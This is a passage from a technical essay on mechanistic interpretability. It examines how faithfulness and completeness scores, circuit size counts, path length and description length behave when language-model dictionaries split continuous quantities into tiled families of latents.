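Averages can hide a different kind of gap. Suppose 95% of prompts have dial settings spread evenly from 0 to 50, and the other 5% have settings spread evenly from 50 to 90. The dictionary has the original ten latents, and each feeds only its counterpart in the brightness family, so each edge is as strong as its dial latent's activation.

In a graph pooled over all prompts, the edges for the tiles centred on 10 to 40 score 0.19 on average. Those for the tiles at 0 and 50 score about 0.10, and those for the tiles at 60, 70, 80 and 90 score at most 0.0125. An absolute threshold of 0.05 keeps the edges for the tiles at 0 to 50 and deletes those for the other four.

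If researchers replace the deleted latents with zeros, the circuit gives exactly the right brightness up to a setting of 50 and the wrong one above it. From 60 upwards, the lamp stays dark. Yet the circuit is right on 95% of prompts, five points below the full model, and most researchers would call that faithful.

Completeness tests on the same prompts don't reveal that the deleted latents are missing from the circuit. Without the circuit, the model gives the right brightness only for values of 60 and above, which make up just under 4% of prompts, so the circuit seems to contain nearly everything. Comparing the accuracies of the circuit and the full model after removing a subset K from both gives an equally good result. The deleted latents matter only on the rare 5% of prompts, so the two accuracies can't differ by more than five points for any K.

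Researchers can avoid this by testing each range of settings separately, or by giving all settings equal weight. With equal weight, the circuit is right only 56% of the time. A single prompt with a setting of 70 would also expose the gap, because the circuit contains none of the latents active there. But researchers must know which quantity to vary, and they may not know that until they understand the circuit.

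Real data could easily be this uneven. If most documents in a dataset wrap their lines at 70 or 80 characters, a pooled linebreaking circuit could lose the latents for longer lines with little drop in average accuracy.

### Contributions that add up

Chen and colleagues try to explain why circuits are incomplete by describing the inputs to a component as forming one of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so removing any one disables it. An OR gate needs only one, so it still works as long as one remains. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, and the effect shrinks as more inputs are removed.

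The researchers tell the gates apart by finding two circuits for the same task. The first contains the edges that matter when they put corrupted activations into a normal run, and the second contains those that matter when they put normal activations into a corrupted run. Edges found only in the first circuit belong to AND gates, edges found only in the second belong to OR gates, and edges found in both belong to ADDER gates. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the name task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges instead of one changed the output substantially more for ADDER gates but made little difference for AND gates.

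Tiles that each contribute part of a sum fit the description of an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues prove that a circuit must include every edge of every ADDER gate to be either fully faithful or fully complete. By that standard, any pruning of a tiled family makes the circuit incomplete. The standard is strict because it counts a circuit as incomplete whether it has lost one of two equal tiles, which is half the mechanism, or one of forty, which is only 2.5%.

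The same tiles can also behave like an OR gate, depending on what researchers measure. In the half-tiles example, the two sets of latents add up if researchers measure the lamp's brightness, but either set is enough if they measure whether the lamp is more than half bright. Chen and colleagues point out that a search for the smallest faithful circuit will keep only one branch of an OR gate. Such a search could therefore end up with half the tiles.

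It isn't clear how well their method would sort weak tiles. They warn that it can mistake ADDER edges for AND or OR edges if the two circuits differ in size, so they make the circuits the same size. Even then, when many edges have nearly equal scores, some could fall just inside the cutoff in one circuit and just outside it in the other. Their experiments also used connections between attention heads and MLPs, not between latents.

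Contributions that cancel can also distort completeness scores. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the task alone, while a second always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1, so they cancel. A circuit with the first node and the +1 node gives wrong answers and counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. Pruning can create a similar situation if it keeps a tile that contributes +3 and deletes a neighbour that contributes −2.

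The same example shows that splitting a node can change whether a circuit passes a minimality test, which is meant to detect unnecessary nodes. If the +1 and −1 nodes are merged into one, removing it has no effect, so the test marks it as unnecessary. If they are separate, each seems essential because removing either one alone ruins the output. A family of tiles with opposing effects could pass the test for the same reason, even if the model didn't need the family.

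### What the graph scores are good for

Ameisen and colleagues write that they find their scores useful for tracking improvements in dictionaries and for flagging prompts that their method handles badly. They don't treat the scores as "fundamental quantities to be optimized", and they never claimed that the scores prove a circuit complete.

Most of the objections above matter little for those purposes. A measure of how much a dictionary leaves unexplained shouldn't change just because a latent splits into equal parts, so it is an advantage that the unpruned scores stay the same. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* uses the scores this way to compare dictionaries on unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. It finds that a nested design, intended to describe whole turns of a conversation, scores better than per-token latents aggregated over each turn afterwards.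 The nested design does so even though it reconstructs individual tokens slightly worse, with a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162, so the scores measure something that reconstruction error alone does not.

A low score is also a warning, as *circuit-tracer* cautions that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow comes from error nodes, as it does for the scrambled password prompt. A high score is less informative, especially when a graph has many opposing edges, because cancellation can make the error nodes look smaller than they are.

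The defence is weaker for pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest using the scores to decide how much to prune, and what the lost share contains matters a great deal for that decision. The score would be the same whether pruning removed small contributions from hundreds of unrelated latents or every tile of a single quantity. Researchers who use the score to choose a threshold should therefore check what they delete as well as how much the score falls.

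## Node counts, edge counts and path lengths as measures of simplicity

Keeping more nodes usually raises a graph's completeness score, so researchers also need a measure that gets worse as the graph grows, and most use its size. But deleting parts that matter also lowers the number of nodes or edges, so many studies fix a level of performance and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

### The smallest circuit that does the job

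Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) base the main result of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on a count of this kind. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

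Node and edge counts use very small units. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head (one entry in its vectors), or a point where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel therefore forms a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value. They then counted the edges between these nodes and took the geometric mean over the tasks. By this measure, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

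Some of the circuits are tiny. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a simplified version of the one that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Even so, the researchers spent about a day of work on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

The 16-fold difference in edge count isn't evidence that the sparse model uses a simpler algorithm. The search deletes nodes, not single edges, and nearly all weights in a dense model are nonzero, so the dense circuits include every connection between surviving nodes, even negligible ones. A dense model could also have 16 times as many edges if it did exactly what the sparse one does but spread each node's computation evenly over four nodes, because each edge could then become four times four edges. Anyone reading the dense model's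 weights would still have to deal with that spreading, so the difference does matter for how hard the model is to read.

### Performance at every size

The smallest circuit also depends on the chosen performance target. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing one by testing circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. At each size they calculate faithfulness as a ratio:

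f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to an altered version of the prompt, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

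CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is high when circuits of many sizes do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero when circuits of every size behave like the full model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition that used these scores. One of the entries came from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who averaged the edge rankings of four methods. On the name task with GPT-2 small, they reached a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, compared with a CMD of 0.75 for random circuits. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly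 than the full model did, which can happen if they leave out parts that favour the wrong one. (The two scores must come from different selections of edges. If f averaged 2.43 over all sizes, CMD would be at least 1.43.)

Both scores combine faithfulness and size, but they are weak measures of whether a person could read the circuit. Nine tenths of the area under the curve comes from circuits with more than 10% of the edges. If faithfulness rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the circuit has 0.1% of the edges, CMD is 0.0005. If the circuit needs ten times as many edges, CMD is 0.005, and rounding to two decimals almost erases the difference.

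Leaving out contributions that cancel others can raise a circuit's CPR. If one tile contributes +3 to the preference and another −2, a circuit with only the +3 tile has a faithfulness of 3, even though it misrepresents the model. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), CMD penalizes methods that correctly rank harmful components as important, because they include those components early, which lowers faithfulness at small circuit sizes.

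### What a count takes for granted

The argument for counting nodes and edges is that each node is a separate thing to understand and each edge is a separate fact about how the model works. A circuit with fewer of them is therefore simpler because there is less to understand.

Edge count is a reasonable measure of simplicity for some circuits. For example, if ten latents for countries each have an edge to the latent for its capital, the ten edges represent ten separate facts.

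Each of the ten dial latents has an edge to its counterpart among the ten brightness latents, so this graph has as many nodes and edges as the graph of capitals. But after looking at the tiles centred on 10, 20 and 30, a reader can predict that there will be one at 40, how wide it will be and which brightness latent it feeds. The remaining nodes and edges mostly confirm a rule the reader already knows.

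Real tilings are less regular. The count latents in Haiku get wider along the line, and most of the tilings in Llama were messy and partly redundant. A reader could predict the next tile only roughly and would have to learn each departure from the pattern. So a real tiled circuit should fall somewhere between the dial and the capitals, but a count can't show where.

Edge counts can overstate a circuit's complexity even when each edge has a good explanation of its own, because ten correct explanations can amount to a single fact. Every edge in the dial graph, for example, has a correct explanation, such as "when the dial is near 30, the lamp is about a third as bright as it can be". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have good explanations of their own, unlike the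 weights of dense models. This supports reading such models one edge at a time, but it doesn't show that each edge represents a separate fact.

Gao and colleagues already use this reasoning in one place. In the circuit for closing lists, two attention layers write to the same channel, and their contributions rise and fall together. Replacing the later contribution with a linear function of the earlier one raised the model's loss on general code by only 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when the later contribution was deleted, so the researchers dropped it and scaled up the earlier one. The simplified circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so the count of 4 edges depends on a judgement about what was redundant. Gao and colleagues warn that merging nodes in this way can hide superposition.

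### Splitting a latent into K parts

A measure of the model's computation shouldn't change when a dictionary represents the same computation with more latents. We can test a measure on a chain in which a token feeds latent A, A feeds latent B, and B feeds the output. The test replaces A, or each of the two latents, with ten equal parts.

| Version of the chain | Latents | Edges | Average path length |
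|---|---|---|---|
| A and B whole | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A in ten parts | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| Both in ten parts, each part of A feeding only its counterpart | 20 | 30 | 3 |
| Both in ten parts, each part of A feeding every part of B | 20 | 120 | 3 |

The number of latents grows in proportion to K, while path length stays the same. The number of edges between A and B grows to between K and K², depending on how the two families connect.

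These counts are taken before pruning, which can reverse the effect. If an absolute threshold deletes all the parts of a split mechanism, the graph shrinks and looks simpler only because it has lost that mechanism. If pruning instead keeps a fixed number of nodes, the node count can't change, so the damage appears only in what the graph leaves out.

Requiring a circuit to reach a certain performance prevents a mechanism from disappearing unnoticed, but the count still grows when the mechanism is split into more parts. If the circuit needs 90% of the mechanism's effect to reach the target, it must include 9 of 10 equal parts, or 36 of 40.

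How researchers average over tasks also matters. If splitting gave one of 20 tasks a hundred times as many edges, the geometric mean that Gao and colleagues use would rise by only 26%. An ordinary average would rise to nearly six times its original value if the tasks had started with equal circuits. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible protection against one tiled quantity, but it doesn't protect against a dictionary that tiles quantities in most tasks.

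CPR and CMD count edges as a share of all possible edges, which helps if splitting is uniform. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and ten of them, all between latents, do the whole task in equal parts. If a method ranks these ten first, faithfulness reaches 1 with 1% of the edges, and CMD is 0.005. If a new dictionary splits every latent into ten and each edge becomes a hundred, the task needs 1,000 of 100,000 edges, which is still 1%, so CMD stays the same.

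But tiling affects only continuous quantities. If only the latents in this mechanism split, and they have no other edges, the task needs 1,000 of 1,990 edges, or about half. CMD rises to 0.25 without any change in the model. The published scores don't have this problem, because the benchmark's nodes are usually attention heads and whole MLPs, but it would arise if someone applied the same scores to latents.

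The benchmark also suggests a possible fix. When a circuit includes only some of a component's neurons, Mueller and colleagues count each neuron as a fraction of the component's edges. Counting each of K tiles as 1/K of a node would likewise remove the effect of splitting, but researchers would first have to know which latents belong together.

### What path length misses

Ameisen and colleagues use average path length as their measure of how simple a graph is, on the grounds that a reader has fewer links to interpret in a short causal chain. They consider all paths from the tokens to the output and measure how much influence travels along paths of each length. If pₗ is the share that travels along paths of exactly l edges, the average is

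average path length = Σₗ l × pₗ

This explains why the measure passes the splitting test. When A and B are each split into ten parts, one path becomes a hundred, each with a hundredth of the strength. All are three edges long, so p₃ is still 1.

Average path length is useful for comparing dictionaries that treat layers differently. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. An important reason for such differences is amplification, in which similar latents activate one another in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaces them with latents in layer 1 that write to all later layers.

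The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism. The lower average path length may therefore reflect a better summary, a lost step or both.

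Path length also doesn't reflect a graph's width. A graph with one chain of three edges has the same average path length as a graph with 10,000 parallel chains of three edges, even if each chain does something different. Average path length therefore can't distinguish a graph that computes a single smooth map from one that stores thousands of unrelated facts, whereas a node count would at least be higher for the second graph.

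Adding an edge to a graph can lower its average path length. If a graph contains one path of four edges and gains a direct edge from a token to the output with the same influence as that path, the average falls from 4 to 2.5, although the reader still has to understand the whole original path.

Reconstruction errors can also make a graph look simpler, because the average path length leaves out any influence that starts at an error node. Suppose half the influence travels along a path of one edge and half along a path of five. With a perfect dictionary, the average is 3. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors, the long path loses much more influence than the short one, and the average falls to about 2.2. Per-layer transcoders lose more influence to errors on the way to the tokens, so their average of 3.7 may understate how long their chains are.

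### Pairs of latents in attention

The ordinary edges in an attribution graph take attention patterns as given. To explain a pattern, researchers have to explain the score that a head computes between two positions. The head turns the residual stream at the current position into a query and the residual stream at an earlier position into a key, and the score is their dot product. If active latents i at the current position have activations aᵢ and active latents j at the earlier one have activations bⱼ, the part of the score that comes from latents is

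score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ depends on the two decoder directions and the head's weights. Each term belongs to a pair of latents, and neither latent contributes to it alone. Ameisen and colleagues warn of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". With Haiku's average of 235 active latents per token, a late layer could have about 55,000 pairs for one head and two positions. They also suspect that several heads sometimes share a job, in which case each head has its own table of pairs.

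Tiling makes this worse when the head compares two continuous quantities, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the character count and the line width. For example, a head might compare the dial with a second dial mentioned earlier in the text and attend strongly when their settings are close. If each dial has ten latents, the complete table has 100 entries. Halving the width and spacing of both tilings gives each dial 19 latents and the table 361 entries, although the head still makes one comparison.

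Most of these entries are predictable. If the score depends only on the difference between the settings, every pair of tiles with the same difference between their centres has the same entry. The table of 100 entries then has only 19 different values, one for each difference from −90 to 90 in steps of ten. A smooth curve through those values would describe the whole table.

The problem is much smaller on a single prompt, where two tiles are usually active for each dial, so a reader sees four pairs. The full table matters to someone who pools prompts or wants to know how the head behaves in general.

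A model can also compare quantities without tiles. In the circuit for closing lists, Gao and colleagues found that the magnitude of a single channel represents nesting depth. An attention head uses this channel in its query and responds strongly only above a certain depth. This takes very few edges, partly because the model compares the depth with a fixed cutoff. Haiku has to compare two quantities that both vary, which is harder to do with one number for each.

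The small circuit has a weakness as well. It estimates depth by averaging over the preceding tokens, so a long list dilutes the signal. The researchers used this to predict that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. (Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.)

A low count can also understate how much there is to explain. Gao and colleagues describe a node in this task with three meaningful levels, for being outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. It counts as one node, whereas a dictionary might use three latents for the same levels. A reader still has to learn what each level means. The researchers also forced every node to take only two values, and this often preserved performance, but not on every task.

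### The reader's workload and the model's computation

The complaint about tiles is weaker for a reader who hasn't noticed the curve. She can't use it to predict anything, so she has to inspect forty latents one by one, and her work grows with their number. The researchers in the linebreaking study were in this position before they tested their latents on text with known counts, and a size measure would have described their situation quite accurately.

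The same thing happens with concepts that aren't continuous. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent was active on only some. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. With a larger dictionary, a reader would therefore have to examine more latents to learn how Haiku comes to say "during", even though the model is the same.

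So counts can be a fair measure of how much work a particular reader must do to understand a particular description. But they don't measure how complicated the model's computation is, because noticing the curve reduces the reader's work without changing the model.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much a circuit's size can depend on the units used to describe it. They looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. For the same tasks, circuits made of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of individual entries in the MLPs' output vectors. They suggest this is because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units, while nothing similar makes the individual output entries natural units.

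The count also depended on the selection method. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as many units as they needed with SAE latents. Their SAE circuits could also include an error term, which counts as one node however much the dictionary misses. A circuit can therefore be small because a poor dictionary leaves much of the computation in a few error nodes.

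Counts are more informative about the model when the units and the selection method stay fixed. If researchers trace the circuit for a task before and after further training, using the same dictionary and performance target, a large drop in the circuit's size suggests that the model now does the task differently. They would still have to check that the dictionary fits the changed model as well as it fit the original.

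Node counts are less reliable for comparing two tasks in one model, even with the same dictionary. A task that depends on a year or a temperature may need more latents than one that depends on a country, simply because the dictionary divides years and temperatures into small ranges, with different latents for each.

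## Description length

A node count includes all ten dial latents even if a reader can predict most of them from the first three. Minimum description length, a principle that Rissanen introduced in statistics in 1978, counts only what a reader couldn't have predicted. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits.

### A rule and its corrections

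The message usually has two parts, a model of the data and whatever the model leaves over. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard formula:

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)]

Here x is the data and H is a candidate model. L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number needed to state the data once the receiver has the model. The data takes fewer bits when the model gives it a higher probability; an outcome with probability 1/8, for instance, takes 3 bits.

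Suppose someone wants to send the lamp's measured brightness at all 91 whole-number settings from 0 to 90, with 8 bits per reading. A plain list takes 728 bits. The sender could instead give the brightness at both ends, which takes 16 bits, and say that it rises evenly in between. If each reading is equally likely to be on the line, one step above or one step below, a correction takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per setting. The whole message takes about 160 bits. A rule with 91 adjustable numbers could match every reading, but would need as many bits as the list.

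These totals are meaningful only for a stated code, which is a convention fixed in advance for writing down rules and corrections. The plain list and the line with corrections are two such codes.

### What an edge list charges for

An edge list is also a code. For each edge, it names the source and the target and gives the weight. With S possible sources, T possible targets and 8 bits per weight, a list of E edges costs

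E × (8 + log₂ ST) bits

The list uses 146 bits to describe ten edges between ten dial latents and ten brightness latents, and the same number to describe ten edges between ten countries and their capitals. It encodes every edge in full, as if the edges were independent, because its format can't express that one edge follows the pattern of the last.

That is about right for the capitals, which are separate facts, but far too much for the dial. The dial's whole list can be replaced by one weight and one short rule saying that each latent feeds its counterpart.

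### Ten thousand weights from one curve

The possible saving is larger when the families are larger and every source has a virtual weight to every target. Two families of 100 tiles have 100 × 100 = 10,000 virtual weights between them. At 8 bits each, these take 80,000 bits to describe.

The geometry of the curve limits how these weights can vary. At a single position, each weight is the dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector. If the source decoders lie in six dimensions, like the curve for Haiku's character count, six coordinates specify each decoder. Six coordinates are also enough for each encoder, because the rest of the encoder doesn't affect these dot products. That makes 600 + 600 = 1,200 numbers. Of these, 6 × 6 = 36 are redundant, because changing the coordinate system inside the six dimensions changes the coordinates but not the weights. The table therefore has 1,164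 free numbers.

In the language of linear algebra, the table has a rank of at most six. A table with m rows, n columns and rank r has r(m + n − r) free numbers, so the saving over a full list is

mn − r(m + n − r) = (m − r)(n − r)

With 100 tiles in each family, low rank saves 94 × 94 = 8,836 numbers. With ten tiles in each, it saves 4 × 4 = 16, reducing the total from 100 to 84. The saving depends on how fine the tiling is, and it is small for Haiku, which has ten count latents in six dimensions.

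A stronger regularity shortens the description further. The weights may depend only on the offset between two tiles, as in the table of attention scores for two dials. A single list of 199 weights, called a kernel, then fills the whole table. The kernel may itself follow a short formula. For example, a sum of three waves gives a table of rank six and takes nine numbers: a height, a frequency and a starting point for each wave. Something like this is plausible for Haiku, because the similarity between its count latents' decoders is wave-like.

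| Code for the weights | Numbers, 100 tiles per family | Numbers, 10 tiles per family |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rank six | 1,164 | 84 |
| One number per offset | 199 | 19 |
| Three waves | 9 | 9 |

The two regularities don't always occur together. If each tile has a weight of 1 to its counterpart and 0 to every other tile, the kernel needs a single number, but the table has rank 100, so the rank code saves nothing.

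The kernel codes also need bits to specify where each latent belongs on the curve, because latents in a trained dictionary come in no particular order. Putting 100 latents in order takes about 525 bits, or 1,050 for both families. This brings the three-wave code to about 1,120 bits, still only a seventieth of the full list. Most of those bits describe how the dictionary divides the curve, and only 72 describe the map from one quantity to the other.

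Real weights won't fit the waves exactly. If the corrections take 2 bits per weight, they add 20,000 bits, and the message is about a quarter as long as the full list, instead of a seventieth. Haiku's tiles also get wider along the line, so the rule would need a stretched scale. The message may not need all the corrections, depending on its purpose. Many could be interference, which an account of the model's behaviour can leave out.

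### Dictionaries as compressed messages

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to SAEs. In their account, a sender transmits the latent activations for each input, along with a decoder that turns them back into approximate model activations. They set the cost of the decoder aside, because the sender pays it once, while the cost of the activations grows with the dataset. For one input, the activations cost at most about

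L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per activation and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. The logarithm is the cost of naming an active latent.

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per activation, Ayonrinde and colleagues get 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, they imagine a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they multiply the 7 bits by the logarithm of the number of latents. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, but by a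 much smaller margin, and it has the advantage of being allowed some error.

They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Narrower SAEs had many active latents, each for a small fragment of a digit. Wider ones had latents for nearly whole digits, much like the training images, and a pure sparsity penalty would have favoured the widest SAE.

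Description length can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version has fewer active latents on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. But specifying which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per input with three latents and 0.938 with two. If A and B nearly always occur together, the three-latent version takes fewer bits, so the split is worthwhile by this standard.

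Ayonrinde and colleagues also require latents to be independently additive, meaning that a reader can understand each one alone and add up the explanations. Tilings fail this requirement because one dial latent's activation doesn't determine the setting, so its explanation is incomplete without its neighbour's. They do allow tree-shaped families of latents, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is, and a reader interprets each family as one multidimensional feature. A tiled curve would fit this format better than it fits a flat list.

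### Cheap activations, expensive edges

A description of activations specifies which latents are active on each prompt, while a description of a computation specifies how latents in one place determine latents in another. A wider dictionary can shorten the first description but lengthen the second.

In the dial example, suppose the dial takes only whole-number settings and each dial latent feeds only its counterpart in the brightness family. With ten or 19 latents in each family, most settings activate two dial latents, but with 91, each setting activates only its own latent. The activation figures in the table use the formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues, at 7 bits per activation. Where there are tiles, these figures are for settings between two centres. The edge figures use the edge-list code.

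| Latents per family | Dial activations, bits per prompt | Edges, bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6 | 146 |
| 19 | 22.5 | 313 |
| 91 | 13.5 | 1,912 |

Going from ten latents to 91 saves about a third of the bits on each prompt, but describing the edges takes 13 times as many bits. If every source could have an edge to every target, the number of weights would rise from 100 to 8,281.

Adding the two description lengths doesn't show which dictionary is better. The sender sends the edges once but the activations for every prompt, so the wide dictionary has the shorter total after about 300 prompts. Over millions of prompts, the edges add almost nothing to the total. But a person who wants to understand the lamp doesn't read all those activations. She has to learn the mechanism, which the edges describe. An SAE chosen for its short description of activations may therefore be a poor choice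 for circuits.

A better code for the edges, which uses the rule for counterparts instead of a list, removes most of the conflict. The edges then take about the same number of bits at any width, apart from the bits needed to put the latents in order.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They measure the length of a description of the computation itself, though they count steps of calculation instead of bits. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without making the bound much weaker.

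The models are one-layer transformers without MLPs that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and the accuracy averages 99.92% over 151 models. A proof that separates the model's paths and checks each one takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs that use more of the mechanism take about 2²¹ or 2²² operations, and the better ones guarantee 60 to 70%.

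Gross and colleagues also count each proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. This count is close to a description length. It is about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive proof and between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the others, and shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

One part of the mechanism is a smooth map, which an edge list describes badly. The attention head scores every pair of a current number and an earlier number, giving a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. In the trained models this table is almost exactly rank one. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of one independent pattern, is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. The scores hardly depend on the current number and rise by about 1.24 for each step in the earlier one, so the head attends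 most to the largest number. A single slope can therefore nearly replace the 4,096 entries.

The small remainder still makes a short proof difficult. The table is a product of several weight matrices, and the researchers tried to simplify these one at a time. Each simplification introduced a small error, but a proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. A short proof therefore requires both a short rule and a way to show, with little computation, that the remainder doesn't matter. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why it doesn't.

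*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is, regardless of the method that produced it. The worked examples so far are small.

### Hundreds of neurons and one integral

The closest precedent for treating a tiled family as one object is *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which studies small transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 neurons compute one from the other, so they could only list the outputs for every input.

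The model represents a number a as a point on a circle, (cos ka, sin ka), for a few frequencies k. In the model that Yip and colleagues describe in most detail, there are four. (The frequencies include a factor of 2π/59, so that 59 steps return to the start.) Attention averages the points for a and b. By a trigonometric identity, the average is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

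This contains the sum a + b, but at half the required frequency, so the MLP has to double the frequency. The model can then score each candidate answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Its input weights pick out an angle φᵢ on the circle, and its output weights follow an angle almost exactly twice as large. Apart from a scale factor common to all neurons of that frequency, neuron i adds

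wᵢ × ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score of answer c, where wᵢ is its weight. (When cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the sign inside ReLU flips, but the result below stays the same.)

The angles φᵢ are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron's contribution is therefore like the area of a thin rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the expression as its height, and adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve. That area is an integral with a simple value:

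∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the model needs.

No single neuron computes this score, and describing the neurons one by one misses that they are samples of one curve. Listing the connections from the 512 neurons to the 59 possible answers takes 512 × 59 = 30,208 numbers. Describing each neuron by a frequency, an angle and a weight takes 1,536. Replacing the sum over neurons with the integral takes only four frequencies and four overall strengths, but this omits the difference between the sum and the integral.

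Checking every input showed that this difference was only 3 to 5% of the integral's average size. To show that the explanation compresses the model, Yip and colleagues also bounded the error without running through the inputs. The curve's height can change only at a limited rate, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how wrong the sum can be. The bound holds for every a, b and c, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The bounds were 48 to 70%, which counts as informative here because it is below 100%. They are still more than ten times the true errors, because the method doesn't account for errors that cancel when rectangles are too high in one place and too low in the next.

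The integral's error also shows why small weights can matter. The integral predicts that scores shrink when cos(k(a − b)/2) is near zero, but a formula without this shrinkage fits the model's actual scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The neurons have a faint second component, usually at twice the main frequency, whose angles follow the main ones in a regular way, and this explains the better fit. In most neurons the main frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input, so a threshold applied to each neuron could easily discard the rest. Together, these small components across the whole family help the model where its main mechanism is weak.

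The result holds for many models but not all. Of 151 models trained from different random seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. Those 100 models gave 358 combinations of model and frequency, and all the measured errors were below 10% in 82% of these combinations.

In one respect this is a better example of many small contributions than Haiku's character count, because each neuron responds over half the circle, so about half the neurons for a frequency are active on any input, instead of two or three. But these are neurons in a toy model, not latents in a language model. Yip and colleagues say their approach needs a single variable that orders the neurons, weights that match the spacing between neurons, and contributions that change little from one neuron to the next. A regular tiling could meet these conditions, but the messy tilings in Llama might not.

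### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

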